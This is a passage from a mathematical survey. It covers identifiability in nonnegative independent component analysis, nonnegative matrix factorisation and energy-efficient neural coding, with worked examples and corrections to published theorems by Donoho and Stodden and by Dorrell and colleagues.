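Pehlevan and colleagues wanted an algorithm that a brain could plausibly use. They required the network to process each input as it arrives, its outputs to be nonnegative, and each synapse to learn only from the activity of the two neurons it connects. Plumbley and Oja's rule does not meet the last requirement, because it uses a reconstruction error that depends on all the outputs.

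Their solution was *similarity matching*. The network adjusts its nonnegative outputs so that the dot product of the outputs for each pair of samples matches that of the whitened inputs. Rotation does not change dot products, so the whitened inputs have the same dot products as the sources. The sources are also nonnegative, so they are a perfect match. Any other perfect match must be a rotation of the sources, and Plumbley's theorem excludes these if the sources are independent and well grounded and the data are unlimited. With a finite sample, a small rotation may happen to leave every output nonnegative. Pehlevan and colleagues note that uniqueness is hard to establish in general and requires every source to equal zero in at least one sample.

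The resulting network has two layers. In the first, which whitens the data, one group of neurons carries the signals and a second group, the interneurons, removes the correlations between them. In the second layer, each neuron adds its whitened inputs, subtracts a weighted sum of the other neurons' activity and replaces a negative result with zero. Pehlevan and colleagues proved that, once the whitening is exact, the weights that separate the sources are a stationary state, meaning that learning no longer changes them on average. This does not prove that learning will reach those weights.

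In simulations, the network generally came close to recovering the sources. Pehlevan and colleagues mixed 3, 5, 7 or 10 sparse sources and gave the network 100,000 samples. It performed as well as or better than several established algorithms, especially with more sources. They tuned each algorithm's learning rates by comparing its final outputs with the true sources, which a brain could not do, so the simulations show how well the algorithms perform with ideal tuning.

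*Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis* (Lipshutz, Pehlevan and Chklovskii, 2022) later combined whitening and rotation in a single layer. One of its two networks keeps the interneurons and needs two-thirds as many neurons as the two-layer network. The other needs a third as many, because each neuron has two compartments, one that combines the inputs and one that produces the output. On mixtures of sparse sources and of natural images, both were less accurate than the two-layer network and nonnegative PCA. Lipshutz and colleagues regard this as a trade-off between performance and resources. They do not prove that either network converges.

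These networks save neurons, but none of them penalizes activity. Their assumptions about the sources make it possible to separate the sources without a penalty.

### Offsets and energy

In the energy theory, a mixed code can stay nonnegative by using larger offsets, which uses more energy. The outputs in Plumbley's theorem have no adjustable offsets, so a mixed code cannot stay nonnegative this way.

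When each source ranges from 0 to 2a, Plumbley's theorem follows from the inequality behind Theorem 1. Each source is then a symmetric source between −a and a plus a constant a, so an aligned code with weights of 1 has k offsets of a, and their squares add up to ka². Multiplying the code by Q rotates the list of offsets, which leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. But to keep every unit nonnegative, the squared offsets must add up to at least a²(k + X), where X is the sum of the cross terms. X must therefore be zero, so no unit mixes sources. This means Q can only reorder the sources, because changing a source's sign would make a unit negative.

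For example, let a be 1 and rotate the aligned code for two sources by 10 degrees. The offsets change from 1 and 1 to 0.81 and 1.16, but both units need an offset of 1.16. Under Plumbley's conditions, the first unit's offset is 0.35 too low, and nothing can correct this. In the energy theory, one can raise the first unit's offset by 0.35, but this increases the sum of squared offsets from 2.00 to 2.68.

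The energy theory also applies to sources whose minimum is above or below zero. If two sources each range from 1 to 2, the lowest-energy aligned code subtracts 1 from each, so the activities range from 0 to 1. The activity cost lowers each unit's offset until the unit's lowest activity is zero. The units are then well grounded even though the sources were not, and rotating the code by any angle less than 90 degrees increases the energy. Subtracting the mean from the data makes no difference, because the offsets compensate.

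The activity cost, however, does not determine the sign of each source. If a source s has mean zero and lies between −1 and 1, a unit with activity 1 − s uses as much energy on average as one with activity 1 + s. Nonnegative independent component analysis does recover the sign, because an output of −s would be negative. Yuan counts this as an advantage over ordinary independent component analysis, which leaves the signs undetermined.

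Theorem 2 assumes that the data are a scaled and rotated copy of the sources, and whitening brings any invertible mixture of the sources into this form. Whitening also prevents the outputs from dropping or duplicating a source, because there are k outputs and they must be uncorrelated with equal variance. A population of neurons that only reconstructs its input using little energy does not have to whiten that input first.

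The activity cost is also more sensitive than the rectified error to small rotations and rare events. Rotating the evenly spread sources by one degree adds 2.6% to the activity cost but produces a rectified error of only about five millionths of a source's variance. Because the offset depends on the single worst case, one extreme sample can change which code uses the least energy. The rectified error is an average over all samples, so one extreme sample barely affects it in a large data set.

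## The same idea in nonnegative matrix factorisation

Nonnegative independent component analysis assumes that the sources are independent, which rules out many everyday cases. In pictures of a person, an arm cannot be both raised and lowered at once, so the sources "arm raised" and "arm lowered" depend on each other. Nonnegative matrix factorisation makes no assumption about the statistics of the sources, but it requires both the sources and the mixing weights to be nonnegative.

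The data form a matrix X of nonnegative numbers, with one row for each measurement and one column for each sample. The method looks for two nonnegative matrices whose product is X:

X = AS

A is the mixing matrix, which the previous sections called D. Each of its k columns is a *part*, such as the image of a raised arm. Each column of S gives the strength of every part in one sample, so the k rows of S are the sources. With real data, the product AS usually only approximates X, and an algorithm adjusts A and S to reduce the error.

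Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, trace the method's popularity to Lee and Seung's 1999 paper in *Nature*. Lee and Seung factorised a collection of face images, and the columns of A looked like noses, ears and eyes. Fu and colleagues ran the same algorithm on 13,232 face images with k = 49, and their parts also looked like pieces of faces. Nonnegativity makes this result plausible. If a part includes a beard, no other part can cancel it, so that part is of little use for faces without one.

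Nonnegativity makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that the factorisation recovers the parts that generated the data. Donoho and Stodden asked when it does, and when the factorisation is unique, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003).

### Different factorisations of the same data

If X = AS, then X = (AB)(B⁻¹S) for any invertible matrix B, just as in a linear autoencoder without a weight penalty. The new factorisation is equally good whenever neither AB nor B⁻¹S has a negative entry.

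If B only reorders the parts and rescales them by positive factors, AB and B⁻¹S always stay nonnegative, and this ambiguity is harmless. By Minc's lemma, any other invertible B has a negative entry in itself or in its inverse. AB and B⁻¹S may still both be nonnegative, depending on where A and S contain zeros.

Two samples of two measurements, (1, 2) and (2, 1), form a matrix X that has infinitely many nonnegative factorisations. One is X = IX, where I is the identity matrix. Its parts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its sources are the data themselves. Another is X = XI, whose parts are the two samples. A third has the parts (4, 1) and (1, 4), and the first sample is 2/15 of the first part plus 7/15 of the second.

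Adding the samples (1, 0) and (0, 1) determines the two parts up to order and scale. The second measurement of (1, 0) is zero, and nonnegative contributions can't cancel, so any part that contributes to this sample must also be zero there. One part must therefore be a multiple of (1, 0), and by the same argument the other must be a multiple of (0, 1).

### Cones around the data

Donoho and Stodden describe the problem geometrically. The nonnegative combinations of k parts form a cone with its tip at the origin and one edge along each part. X = AS means that this cone contains every sample. Because A is nonnegative, the cone must also lie inside the *orthant*, the region where every measurement is zero or positive. The factorisation is unique if exactly one cone with k edges fits between the data and the boundary of the orthant. In the example, the first two samples leave a gap on either side,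 and the two added samples close it.

If every number in X is positive, the data don't touch the walls of the orthant. Donoho and Stodden pointed out that one can then tilt its edges slightly inward and still enclose the data, and concluded that a unique factorisation requires zeros in X. Their argument works when there are as many parts as measurements, but it can fail with fewer parts. Laurberg and colleagues showed this with six samples, six measurements and three parts. In their example, the six columns of S are the six orderings of 0, 1 and α, and A is the transpose of S. When α is 0.3, the smallest entry of X is 0.09, yet the factorisation is unique, so the zeros that matter are in A and S.

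Laurberg and colleagues also give an exact condition for uniqueness when k equals the rank of X. All factorisations then have the form (AB)(B⁻¹S), so the columns bᵢ of B must satisfy Abᵢ ≥ 0 and span a cone that contains the columns of S. The factorisation is unique if and only if the orthant is the only k-edged cone that meets both requirements. This condition is hard to use because one has to rule out every other cone.

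### Donoho and Stodden's theorem

Donoho and Stodden proposed a more concrete condition for a collection of images of a figure with several limbs. Each limb is in one of a fixed number of positions, and the collection contains every combination of positions. Each limb position covers a pixel that no other limb position covers. According to their theorem, the only factorisation with one part per limb position is the correct one.

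They tested this on Swimmer, a set of 256 images that each show a torso and four limbs, with each limb in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all 16 limb positions, but several of them included a faint copy of the torso. The torso is in every image, which violates the theorem's conditions. Since each limb is in exactly one position in every image, the factorisation can attach the torso to all four positions of any limb without changing the images.

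The theorem is not correct as stated. A counterexample has two limbs with two positions each and one pixel per position, which gives the four images (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Pixels 1 and 4 show one limb, and pixels 2 and 3 show the other. These images meet all the theorem's conditions. If they are the columns of X, the factorisation X = IX gives the four correct parts, but X = XI also gives four parts, each a whole image. Laurberg and colleagues use this matrix to make a different point, that no matrix B connects the two factorisations because X has a rank of only 3.

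The mistake is in a step of the proof that requires many linearly independent images without a given limb position. There are too few of these because every limb is in one of its positions in every image. The Swimmer images, for instance, span only 13 dimensions although they have 16 limb positions. The Swimmer experiment is still evidence that the method can find such parts, but this proof does not explain why.

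### Necessary and sufficient zeros

Laurberg and colleagues found a simple necessary condition. If source j is positive whenever source i is, then in a finite data set there is a positive number c such that sⱼ is at least csᵢ in every sample. Replacing part aᵢ with aᵢ + caⱼ and source sⱼ with sⱼ − csᵢ keeps every part and source nonnegative. It also leaves the product unchanged, because the added and subtracted terms cancel.

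To prevent this, for every ordered pair of sources there must be a sample in which the first is zero and the second is not. The same must hold for the parts, with measurements in place of samples. Checking a given factorisation is easy because it takes k(k − 1) comparisons for each matrix.

The condition is not sufficient. If the columns of S are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), every pair satisfies it, but S has two factorisations, IS and SI. Adding the sample (3, 1, 1) makes the factorisation with A = I unique, even though this sample contains no zeros. It lies outside the cone spanned by the other three, so those three can no longer be the parts.

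Laurberg and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition, which requires one of the two matrices to be *separable*. S is separable if each source is the only active one in at least one sample, and A is separable if each part has a measurement that only it contributes to, like the pixels in Donoho and Stodden's theorem. If A is separable, S must satisfy the necessary condition above, and it must also be possible to number the sources so that, for each n from 1 to k − 1, source n is zero in k − n samples whose values for the later sources are linearly independent. The condition is also sufficient with the roles of A and S swapped.

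### The sufficiently scattered condition

In 2013, Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami, in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited*, introduced a condition that does not require either matrix to be separable. It uses a cone that Donoho and Stodden had studied:

C = all x with x₁ + … + xₖ ≥ √(k − 1) |x|

Here |x| is the length of x. For three sources, rescaling each column of S so that its entries add up to 1 turns the columns into points in a triangle, whose corners represent samples with only one active source. C becomes the circle that touches all three sides and covers about 60% of the triangle. Separability requires points at all three corners, while the new condition requires only that the points surround the circle.

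Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, give a precise definition. S is *sufficiently scattered* if:

- the cone spanned by the columns of S contains C;
- any vector u that has a nonnegative dot product with every column of S, and whose entries add up to exactly |u|, has only one nonzero entry.

If both S and the transpose of A are sufficiently scattered, the factorisation is unique. To see why, suppose AB and B⁻¹S are also nonnegative. Let bᵢ be the columns of B and uᵢ the rows of B⁻¹, and write sum(v) for the sum of the entries of v. Each uᵢ has a nonnegative dot product with every column of S, and therefore with everything in C. Only vectors with sum(uᵢ) ≥ |uᵢ| have this property. The same argument for A gives sum(bᵢ) ≥ |bᵢ|. Therefore:

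1 = |det B| |det B⁻¹| ≤ Πᵢ |bᵢ| |uᵢ| ≤ Πᵢ sum(bᵢ) sum(uᵢ) ≤ 1

The first inequality holds because a determinant is never larger than the product of the lengths of the rows or columns. The last holds because the k numbers sum(bᵢ) sum(uᵢ) add up to the sum of all the entries of BB⁻¹, which is k, and positive numbers with an average of 1 have a product of at most 1. Since the chain begins and ends with 1, every inequality is an equality, so sum(uᵢ) = |uᵢ|. By the second part of the definition, each uᵢ has only one nonzero entry, so B can only reorder and rescale.

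In the six-sample example, S is sufficiently scattered exactly when α is below ½. When α is ½ or more, there is another factorisation, whose B is an orthogonal matrix with −1/3 on the diagonal and 2/3 elsewhere, which mixes all three sources. The condition thus gives the exact threshold for this family, but it is not necessary in general. For example, the four samples (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 1) have a unique factorisation with A = I, although they do not surround the circle. With two sources, C is the whole quadrant, so the condition is the same as separability.

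Testing for sufficient scattering means finding the longest vector x whose entries add up to 1 and whose dot product with every column of S is nonnegative. The condition holds if the maximum length is 1 and only vectors with a single nonzero entry reach it. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. But we can quickly rule the condition out if any source is zero in fewer than k − 1 samples, or if any vector with one zero and k − 1 ones is not a nonnegative combination of the samples.

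Gillis and Luce ran the full test with commercial optimization software, and it took at most 6.3 seconds on average for up to ten sources and ten times as many samples. In *Constrained Matrix and Tensor Factorization*, Huang (2016) argues that the condition is easy to satisfy in practice, but Gillis and Luce's simulations show that this depends on the amount of data. With only five samples per source, many of their random matrices failed even when they were very sparse.

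*Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (Wang and Yuan, 2026) extends the theory to tensors, which are arrays with three or more indices. Its uniqueness criterion combines the dimensions spanned by the parts with the positions of their zeros, and can show that some sparse decompositions are unique when earlier criteria do not. For ordinary matrices, the criterion reduces to separability of both A and S, so it is stricter than sufficient scattering.

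### When only the sources must be nonnegative

In *semi-nonnegative* matrix factorisation, S must be nonnegative but A may have negative entries. Such a factorisation is never unique with two or more sources, however many zeros S contains. For two sources:

a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ = a₁(s₁ + s₂) + (a₂ − a₁)s₂

The right-hand side replaces the source s₁ with the mixture s₁ + s₂, which is also nonnegative. The part a₂ − a₁ may have negative entries, which are now allowed. In the cone picture, the cone can now grow beyond the orthant. Nonnegative independent component analysis excludes the mixture s₁ + s₂ by whitening the data. Without whitening, one needs another criterion to choose among the factorisations.

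A common choice is to minimise the *volume* of A, measured by det(AᵀA), while requiring each column of S to add up to 1. Every sample is then a weighted average of the parts, and the aim is to find the smallest triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, that contains all the samples. The idea comes partly from remote sensing, where each pixel of an image mixes light from several materials and the sources are the fractions of the pixel that each material covers.

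If S is sufficiently scattered and k equals the rank of X, the minimum-volume solution is unique and correct. The proof reuses half of the previous one. Since the columns of both S and B⁻¹S add up to 1, the entries of B⁻¹ add up to k, and the same inequalities show that |det B⁻¹| is at most 1. B multiplies the volume measure by (det B)², which is therefore at least 1, so B cannot reduce the volume. Minimising the volume plays the role that the zeros in A played before. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) instead maximises det(SSᵀ), which works equally well because B divides this quantity by (det B)². The two criteria are equivalent only for exact factorisations.

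In *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) note that even a tiny amount of noise can move the solution far from the truth when the samples are only sufficiently scattered. They prove that the solution is stable if the samples surround a region larger than C. Their bound on the error in A is proportional to the square root of the noise level, or to the noise level itself if S is separable. The amount of noise the proof allows shrinks to zero as the region shrinks to C.

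Minimum volume also fails when every sample is a thorough mixture. Suppose each sample mixes two materials, and the fraction of each ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The smallest segment that contains the data ends at the most extreme samples, so each estimated material is an 80:20 mixture of the real ones. For such data, Qi, Chen and van der Heijden (2026), in *Identification of NMF by choosing maximum-volume basis vectors*, propose maximising the volume instead, which makes the parts as different from each other as possible, and prove that this also identifies the parts under suitable conditions.

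Another option is to penalize the squared entries of A and S. Replacing s₁ with s₁ + s₂ then adds the sum of s₂² + 2s₁s₂ over the samples to the penalty on S, and none of these terms is negative. It also changes the penalty on A by |a₁|² − 2a₁·a₂, which is positive if the parts are orthogonal but can be negative if they overlap strongly. The penalty therefore favors unmixed sources in some data sets and mixed ones in others.

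### Comparison with the energy theory

The energy theory is a semi-nonnegative factorisation with a penalty of this kind. S holds the units' activities, and A holds the read-out weights, which can have either sign. Unlike ordinary matrix factorisation, the theory also allows offsets.

The offset changes which samples matter. In matrix factorisation, the lower bound on each source is fixed at zero, and a source that never reaches zero is hard to identify. In the energy theory, the offsets remove this difficulty. Laurberg and colleagues mention a similar remedy for matrix factorisation. If the data contain an added constant in each row, a version of the method that estimates this constant can have a unique solution even when the ordinary version does not.

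Because of these differences, the two theories can give opposite answers. In the following examples, X contains the sources themselves, so A = I, and all four samples are equally common.

| Samples (s₁, s₂) | Nonnegative factorisation with k = 2 | Activity cost, aligned code | Activity cost, 45° code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) | Not unique | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) | Unique, recovers s₁ and s₂ | 3.0 | 2.0 |

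In the top row, many factorisations fit because neither source reaches zero. But the sources are independent, and the aligned code uses the least energy.

The bottom row uses the samples that had a unique factorisation earlier. On a graph of s₁ against s₂, they form a square standing on one corner. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes this square upright, so the units need smaller offsets. One unit carries (s₁ + s₂ − 1)/√2 and the other (s₁ − s₂ + 1)/√2. Each activity is always 0 or √2, and the code uses a third less energy than the aligned one. The squared read-out weights have the same total in both codes. Matrix factorisation excludes this mixed code because recovering s₂ from it requires a negative weight and an added constant.

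A nonnegative factorisation can therefore be unique without the lowest-energy code being aligned, and vice versa. The energy theory depends on which extreme values of the sources occur together and, with a general mixing matrix, on how much the parts overlap. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues replace the fixed cone C with an ellipse calculated from the sources and the mixing matrix.

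## The exact condition for dependent and mixed sources

Theorem 2 of Whittington and colleagues requires independent sources that affect the data in orthogonal directions. Real data rarely meet either condition. An animal finds food more often in some places than in others, so position and reward depend on each other, and an object's color and the lighting change many of the same pixels in an image. Dorrell and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence in *Range, not Independence* and then the assumption of orthogonal directions in *Convex Efficient Coding*. Both papers give conditions that one can check on any finite set of samples.

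### One mixed unit or several separate ones

In *Range, not Independence*, the code is again linear and nonnegative, and a linear read-out must recover the sources exactly. The total cost is the activity cost plus L times the sum of all squared weights in M and the read-out. The population has at least one more unit than there are sources.

We subtract the mean from each source. If a source's lowest value in the sample is further from the mean than its highest, we also reverse its sign, because a unit that carries the reversed source needs a smaller offset. Let σⱼ² be the variance of source j, Cⱼₗ the covariance of sources j and l, and aⱼ the distance from the mean of source j down to its lowest value in the sample.

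Now take a unit with weight wⱼ on each source j, and let b(w) be the smallest offset that keeps it nonnegative in every sample. Its activity cost is its variance plus b(w)²:

Σⱼ wⱼ²σⱼ² + Σⱼ≠ₗ wⱼwₗCⱼₗ + b(w)²

We could replace this unit with one unit per source, keeping the size of each weight. The separate units cost Σⱼ wⱼ²(σⱼ² + aⱼ²) in total. The terms wⱼ²σⱼ² appear in both costs, so the separate units use less energy exactly when:

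b(w)² + Σⱼ≠ₗ wⱼwₗCⱼₗ > Σⱼ wⱼ²aⱼ²

According to Theorem 2.1 of the paper, the best code is aligned if and only if this inequality holds for every w with at least two nonzero entries. If any such w violates it, the best code is mixed.

For independent sources the covariances are zero and b(w) is at least Σⱼ |wⱼ|aⱼ, so the inequality always holds. Dependent sources can violate it if they never take their worst values for a unit at the same time, which reduces the offset the mixed unit needs, or if their contributions to the unit tend to cancel, which reduces its variance.

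### Removing one sample

Suppose the data consist of four equally likely samples, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The two sources are independent, so the best code is aligned.

If we remove (−1, −1) and keep the other three samples equally likely, the sum s₁ + s₂ is 2 in one sample and 0 in the other two. A unit can therefore represent the sum without an offset in these coordinates, with an activity cost of 4/3. The unit with the lowest activity cost for s₁ alone has activity 1 − s₁, which is 0 in two samples and 2 in the third, so its cost is also 4/3. Separate units for s₁ and s₂ have a total activity cost of 8/3, twice that of the mixed unit.

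We center the sources and reverse their signs to put these numbers into the inequality. Then a₁ and a₂ are both 2/3, the covariance is −4/9, and the mixed unit has weights (−1, −1) and an offset of 2/3 relative to its mean. The left side is 4/9 − 8/9 = −4/9 and the right side is 8/9. The inequality therefore fails by 4/3, which is the difference between the two costs.

The unit that carries s₁ + s₂ cannot replace the other two, because nobody could recover both sources from their sum. Rotating the whole aligned code by 45 degrees does not help either. It produces this cheap unit, but also one that carries s₁ − s₂ and needs a large offset, and the total rises from 8/3 to 4. The saving comes from adding a third unit:

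| Unit | Aligned code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − s₁ | 0.89(1 − s₁) |
| 2 | 1 − s₂ | 0.89(1 − s₂) |
| 3 | silent | 0.54(s₁ + s₂) |
| Activity cost | 2.67 | 2.49 |
| Squared read-out weights | 2 | 2 |

The mixed code uses 7% less energy with the same squared read-out weights. This is why the theorem requires a spare unit.

### Why the weights do not change the answer

The inequality needs to compare only activity costs, although the total cost also includes the weights. Column j of M lists the weights of source j in all the units. In the proof, we fix the length of each column, which also fixes the sum of squared weights in M. The read-out then has the smallest sum of squared weights when the columns are orthogonal, because it doesn't need extra weights to cancel one source while reading another.

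An aligned code has orthogonal columns. Replacing every mixed unit with separate units keeps the column lengths the same, so it cannot increase the weight cost. If the inequality holds for every w, this replacement also reduces the activity cost, so no mixed code is optimal.

If the inequality instead fails for some w, we can improve any aligned code by adding a faint mixed unit with weights εw and weakening the aligned units just enough to keep the column lengths unchanged. This reduces the activity cost by an amount proportional to ε². It also makes the columns slightly non-orthogonal, but that increases the squared read-out weights only in proportion to ε⁴, so the new code is better when ε is small enough.

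The penalty L does not appear in the condition because the aligned code minimises the weight cost given its column lengths. L affects how strongly the units respond and, if the best code is mixed, how much they mix.

### The ellipse test

Theorem 2.1 involves infinitely many inequalities, one for each w. Dorrell and colleagues turn them into a picture. Define a matrix F with a₁², a₂² and so on along the diagonal and −Cⱼₗ everywhere else. The inequality becomes:

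b(w)² > wᵀFw

F also defines an ellipse (an ellipsoid if there are more than two sources), the set of points y where yᵀF⁻¹y = 1. In the direction of a unit vector w, the ellipse extends √(wᵀFw) from its center. The samples extend b(w) in the opposite direction. Since the condition covers both w and −w, the samples must reach at least as far as the ellipse in every direction. In other words, the *convex hull* of the samples, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, must enclose the ellipse.

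With the four samples (±1, ±1), F is the identity matrix and the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. It fits inside the square, touching each side at its midpoint. When we remove (−1, −1), the ellipse flattens into a line segment that sticks out of the remaining triangle. The earlier samples (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), for which the 45-degree code used a third less energy, also fail the condition. They form a diamond around their mean that is too small to contain the circle of radius 1.

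The test also gives how many extreme samples one can remove before the best code changes. Let the sources be spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, and remove the samples near the corners where |s₁| + |s₂| is greater than c. The covariance stays at zero and each source still reaches −1, so the ellipse is still the circle of radius 1. The new edges are c/√2 from the center, so the code stays aligned as long as c is greater than √2. One can therefore remove up to 17% of the square from its corners. By contrast, removing any round hole from the middle that fits within the square leaves the corners in place and changes neither the circle nor the hull.

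Correlation between the sources tilts the ellipse. If (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each make up 45% of the samples and the other two corners 5% each, the correlation is 0.8. The ellipse stretches toward the two less common corners but reaches only 1.34 from the center, short of the corners at 1.41. A unit that carries s₁ − s₂ has a variance of only 0.4, but it needs an offset of 2, so its energy is 4.4, compared with 4 for separate units.

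Dorrell and colleagues checked the condition numerically. They generated many data sets, computed the best code for each, and measured the angle between the weights of the most mixed unit and the nearest source axis. The inequalities correctly predicted which codes were aligned. For the other codes, the size of the largest violation was a good predictor of how much they mixed their sources. A standard measure of statistical dependence between the sources did not predict alignment.

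### Range independence

In the correlated example, all four corners still occur. Sources are *range-independent* if their extreme values occur in every combination, whether or not they are correlated. Range independence is sufficient for an aligned code. For such sources, the offset of a mixed unit is the sum of the offsets its parts would need separately, so its activity in each sample is the sum of the parts' nonnegative activities. The square of such a sum is at least the sum of the squares. If some weights have the opposite sign from the one that uses the least energy, the mixed unit uses even more.

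This argument works for any power of activity greater than 1 and for sources with several dimensions, such as a location on a floor. It does not require the ellipse. However, range independence is not necessary for alignment, since the code for the square with its corners removed is also aligned.

The formula in the published corollary constrains only pairs of sources, which is too weak for three or more. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let s₃ be their product. Every pair of sources takes all four combinations of values, but only four of the eight combinations of all three occur. The sum s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is either 3 or −1, so a unit that carries it needs an offset of only 1 to stay nonnegative. Its energy is 3 + 1 = 4, while three separate units use a total of 6. The verbal version of the corollary, which requires all the corners, is correct.

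Range independence also reveals a mistake in the ellipse theorem. F can have a negative eigenvalue, in which case the equation yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 describes an unbounded curve instead of an ellipse. No finite set of samples can enclose it, and Dorrell and colleagues conclude that the best code must then be mixed. But suppose two sources each take the values −1 and 3 with these probabilities:

| | s₂ = −1 | s₂ = 3 |
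|---|---|---|
| s₁ = −1 | 11/16 | 1/16 |
| s₁ = 3 | 1/16 | 3/16 |

Both means are zero, a₁ and a₂ are 1, and the covariance is 2, so F has eigenvalues 3 and −1. Yet all four corners occur, so the best code is aligned. A unit that carries s₁ + s₂ costs 14 and one that carries s₁ − s₂ costs 18, compared with 8 for separate units. The proof fails where it picks the curve's furthest point in a given direction, because an unbounded curve may have no such point. The inequality in Theorem 2.1 still holds, so one should use it directly whenever F has a negative eigenvalue.

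Sparse dictionaries describe data as sums of a few features chosen from a large set. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a similar condition that the features in an optimal dictionary must satisfy. The features satisfy it automatically if, when any one of them is off, the others still reach the extremes of their ranges.

### Why the problem is convex

So far the network has received the sources directly. Now suppose it receives data x = As, where A is a mixing matrix with linearly independent columns, and has to reconstruct x. If two columns of A point in similar directions, the read-out weights for the two sources are similar too, and a single unit that carries both may reduce the weight cost. An aligned code then no longer minimises that cost, so the proof above fails.

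*Convex Efficient Coding* deals with this by changing what we optimise. A problem is convex if averaging two candidate solutions gives another candidate whose cost is no higher than the average of the two costs. If no small change can improve a solution to a convex problem, that solution is the best overall, because a small step toward any better solution would reduce the cost.

The problem is not convex in the activities themselves. Suppose that in one code the first unit follows s₁ and the second follows s₂, and in another code the two are swapped. Both codes may be optimal, but if we average them, both units follow (s₁ + s₂)/2, and no read-out can recover the sources from that.

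Dorrell and colleagues work with the matrix of dot products between the population's responses to each pair of samples, instead of the activities themselves. Swapping two units does not change this matrix. Placing the populations of two codes side by side and dividing every activity by √2 gives a combined population whose matrix is the average of the original two. The combined population is still linear and nonnegative, and its activity cost and sum of squared incoming weights are each the average of the two original values. Dividing both sets of read-out weights by √2 makes each population contribute half of the output, so the reconstruction is still exact and the sum of squared read-out weights is also the average. Another read-out might lower the cost further, so the total cost is at most the average, as convexity requires.

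The combined population has twice as many units, so this argument requires that many units be available. Dorrell and colleagues assume at least as many units as samples. But if the best code under that assumption uses only k units, it is also the best code for any smaller population with at least k units. Convexity lets us prove that an aligned code is the best of all codes by checking only small changes to it. It does not give a fast algorithm, because deciding whether a matrix of dot products can come from nonnegative activities is NP-hard.

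### Tight scattering

The small change to check is again the addition of a faint mixed unit. Let G = AᵀA, so that Gⱼₗ is the dot product of columns j and l of A. In an aligned code with one unit per source, let gⱼ be the weight of source j. Its total cost is:

Σⱼ [gⱼ²(σⱼ² + aⱼ² + L(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) + L Gⱼⱼ/gⱼ²]

The first part grows with gⱼ and covers activity and incoming weights. The second covers the read-out weights and shrinks as gⱼ grows. Their sum is smallest when:

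gⱼ⁴ = L Gⱼⱼ / (σⱼ² + aⱼ² + L(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)

Now add a unit with weights εw. To leading order, the total cost changes by ε² times b(w)² − wᵀFw, where the entries of F are now:

Fⱼₗ = L Gⱼₗ/(gⱼ²gₗ²) − L(G⁻¹)ⱼₗ − Cⱼₗ

The first term is the saving in read-out weights, the second is the cost of the incoming weights, and the third is the cost of the added variance. On the diagonal these terms add up to aⱼ², as before. The sources are *tightly scattered* with respect to A if:

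- the convex hull of the centered samples encloses the ellipse defined by F;
- b(w)² equals wᵀFw only when w has a single nonzero entry.

The first part means that, to leading order, no faint unit reduces the cost. The second means that the hull and the ellipse touch only at the points where the ellipse is furthest along a source axis. The published definition expresses this with dual cones, but the dual cone of a set that surrounds the origin contains only the zero vector, so the wording here follows the proof. As before, if F has a negative eigenvalue, the safe version of the first part is the inequality b(w)² ≥ wᵀFw.

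Theorem 1 of *Convex Efficient Coding* states that the best code is aligned and represents every source if and only if the sources are tightly scattered with respect to A. As far as Dorrell and colleagues know, this is the first necessary and sufficient condition for any form of semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation.

Given the first part, convexity makes the aligned code a best code, but it may not be the only one. The read-out cost is strictly convex in MᵀM, so every best code must have the same MᵀM and can differ from the aligned code only by a rotation and its offsets. The rotation leaves the variance and the weight cost unchanged, so the squared offsets must have the same sum as in the aligned code, Σⱼ gⱼ²aⱼ². The ellipse gives a lower limit for each squared offset in the rotated code, and these limits add up to the same sum. Every offset must therefore be at its limit. By the second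 part, this happens only if each unit carries a single source.

If the columns of A are orthogonal, Gⱼₗ and (G⁻¹)ⱼₗ are zero for any two different sources. F then has aⱼ² on its diagonal and −Cⱼₗ elsewhere, which gives the ellipse from *Range, not Independence*. The columns can have different lengths because their lengths affect only the weights gⱼ.

### How much overlap is too much

Return to the four equally likely samples (±1, ±1), and let the two columns of A have length 1 and dot product r. Since r is the cosine of the angle between the columns, it measures how much they overlap. The variances and both a₁² and a₂² are 1, and the formulas give:

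F₁₂ = 2r(1 + L/(1 − r²))

The ellipse fits in the square if F₁₂ is between −1 and 1, so the best code is aligned when 2|r|(1 + L/(1 − r²)) is less than 1. At L = 1, an overlap of r = 0.2 gives 0.82, which is low enough. An overlap of 0.25 gives 1.03, so the best code is mixed, even though the sources are independent and the columns are 76 degrees apart.

| Weight penalty L | Largest overlap with an aligned code |
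|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.045 |

When the expression is exactly 1, the second part of tight scattering fails, although the aligned code is still the only optimal one. Adding a faint mixed unit then leaves the cost unchanged to leading order but increases it slightly at the next order. The "only if" direction of the theorem can therefore fail on the boundary.

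Whittington and colleagues gave only an intuitive account of what happens when the columns are not orthogonal. The table shows that reducing L allows more overlap, but never more than 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees. Alignment is therefore not favored for every mixing, however small the weight penalty is. This may be surprising, because the activity cost should dominate when the weight penalty is small, and it favors aligned codes when the sources are independent.

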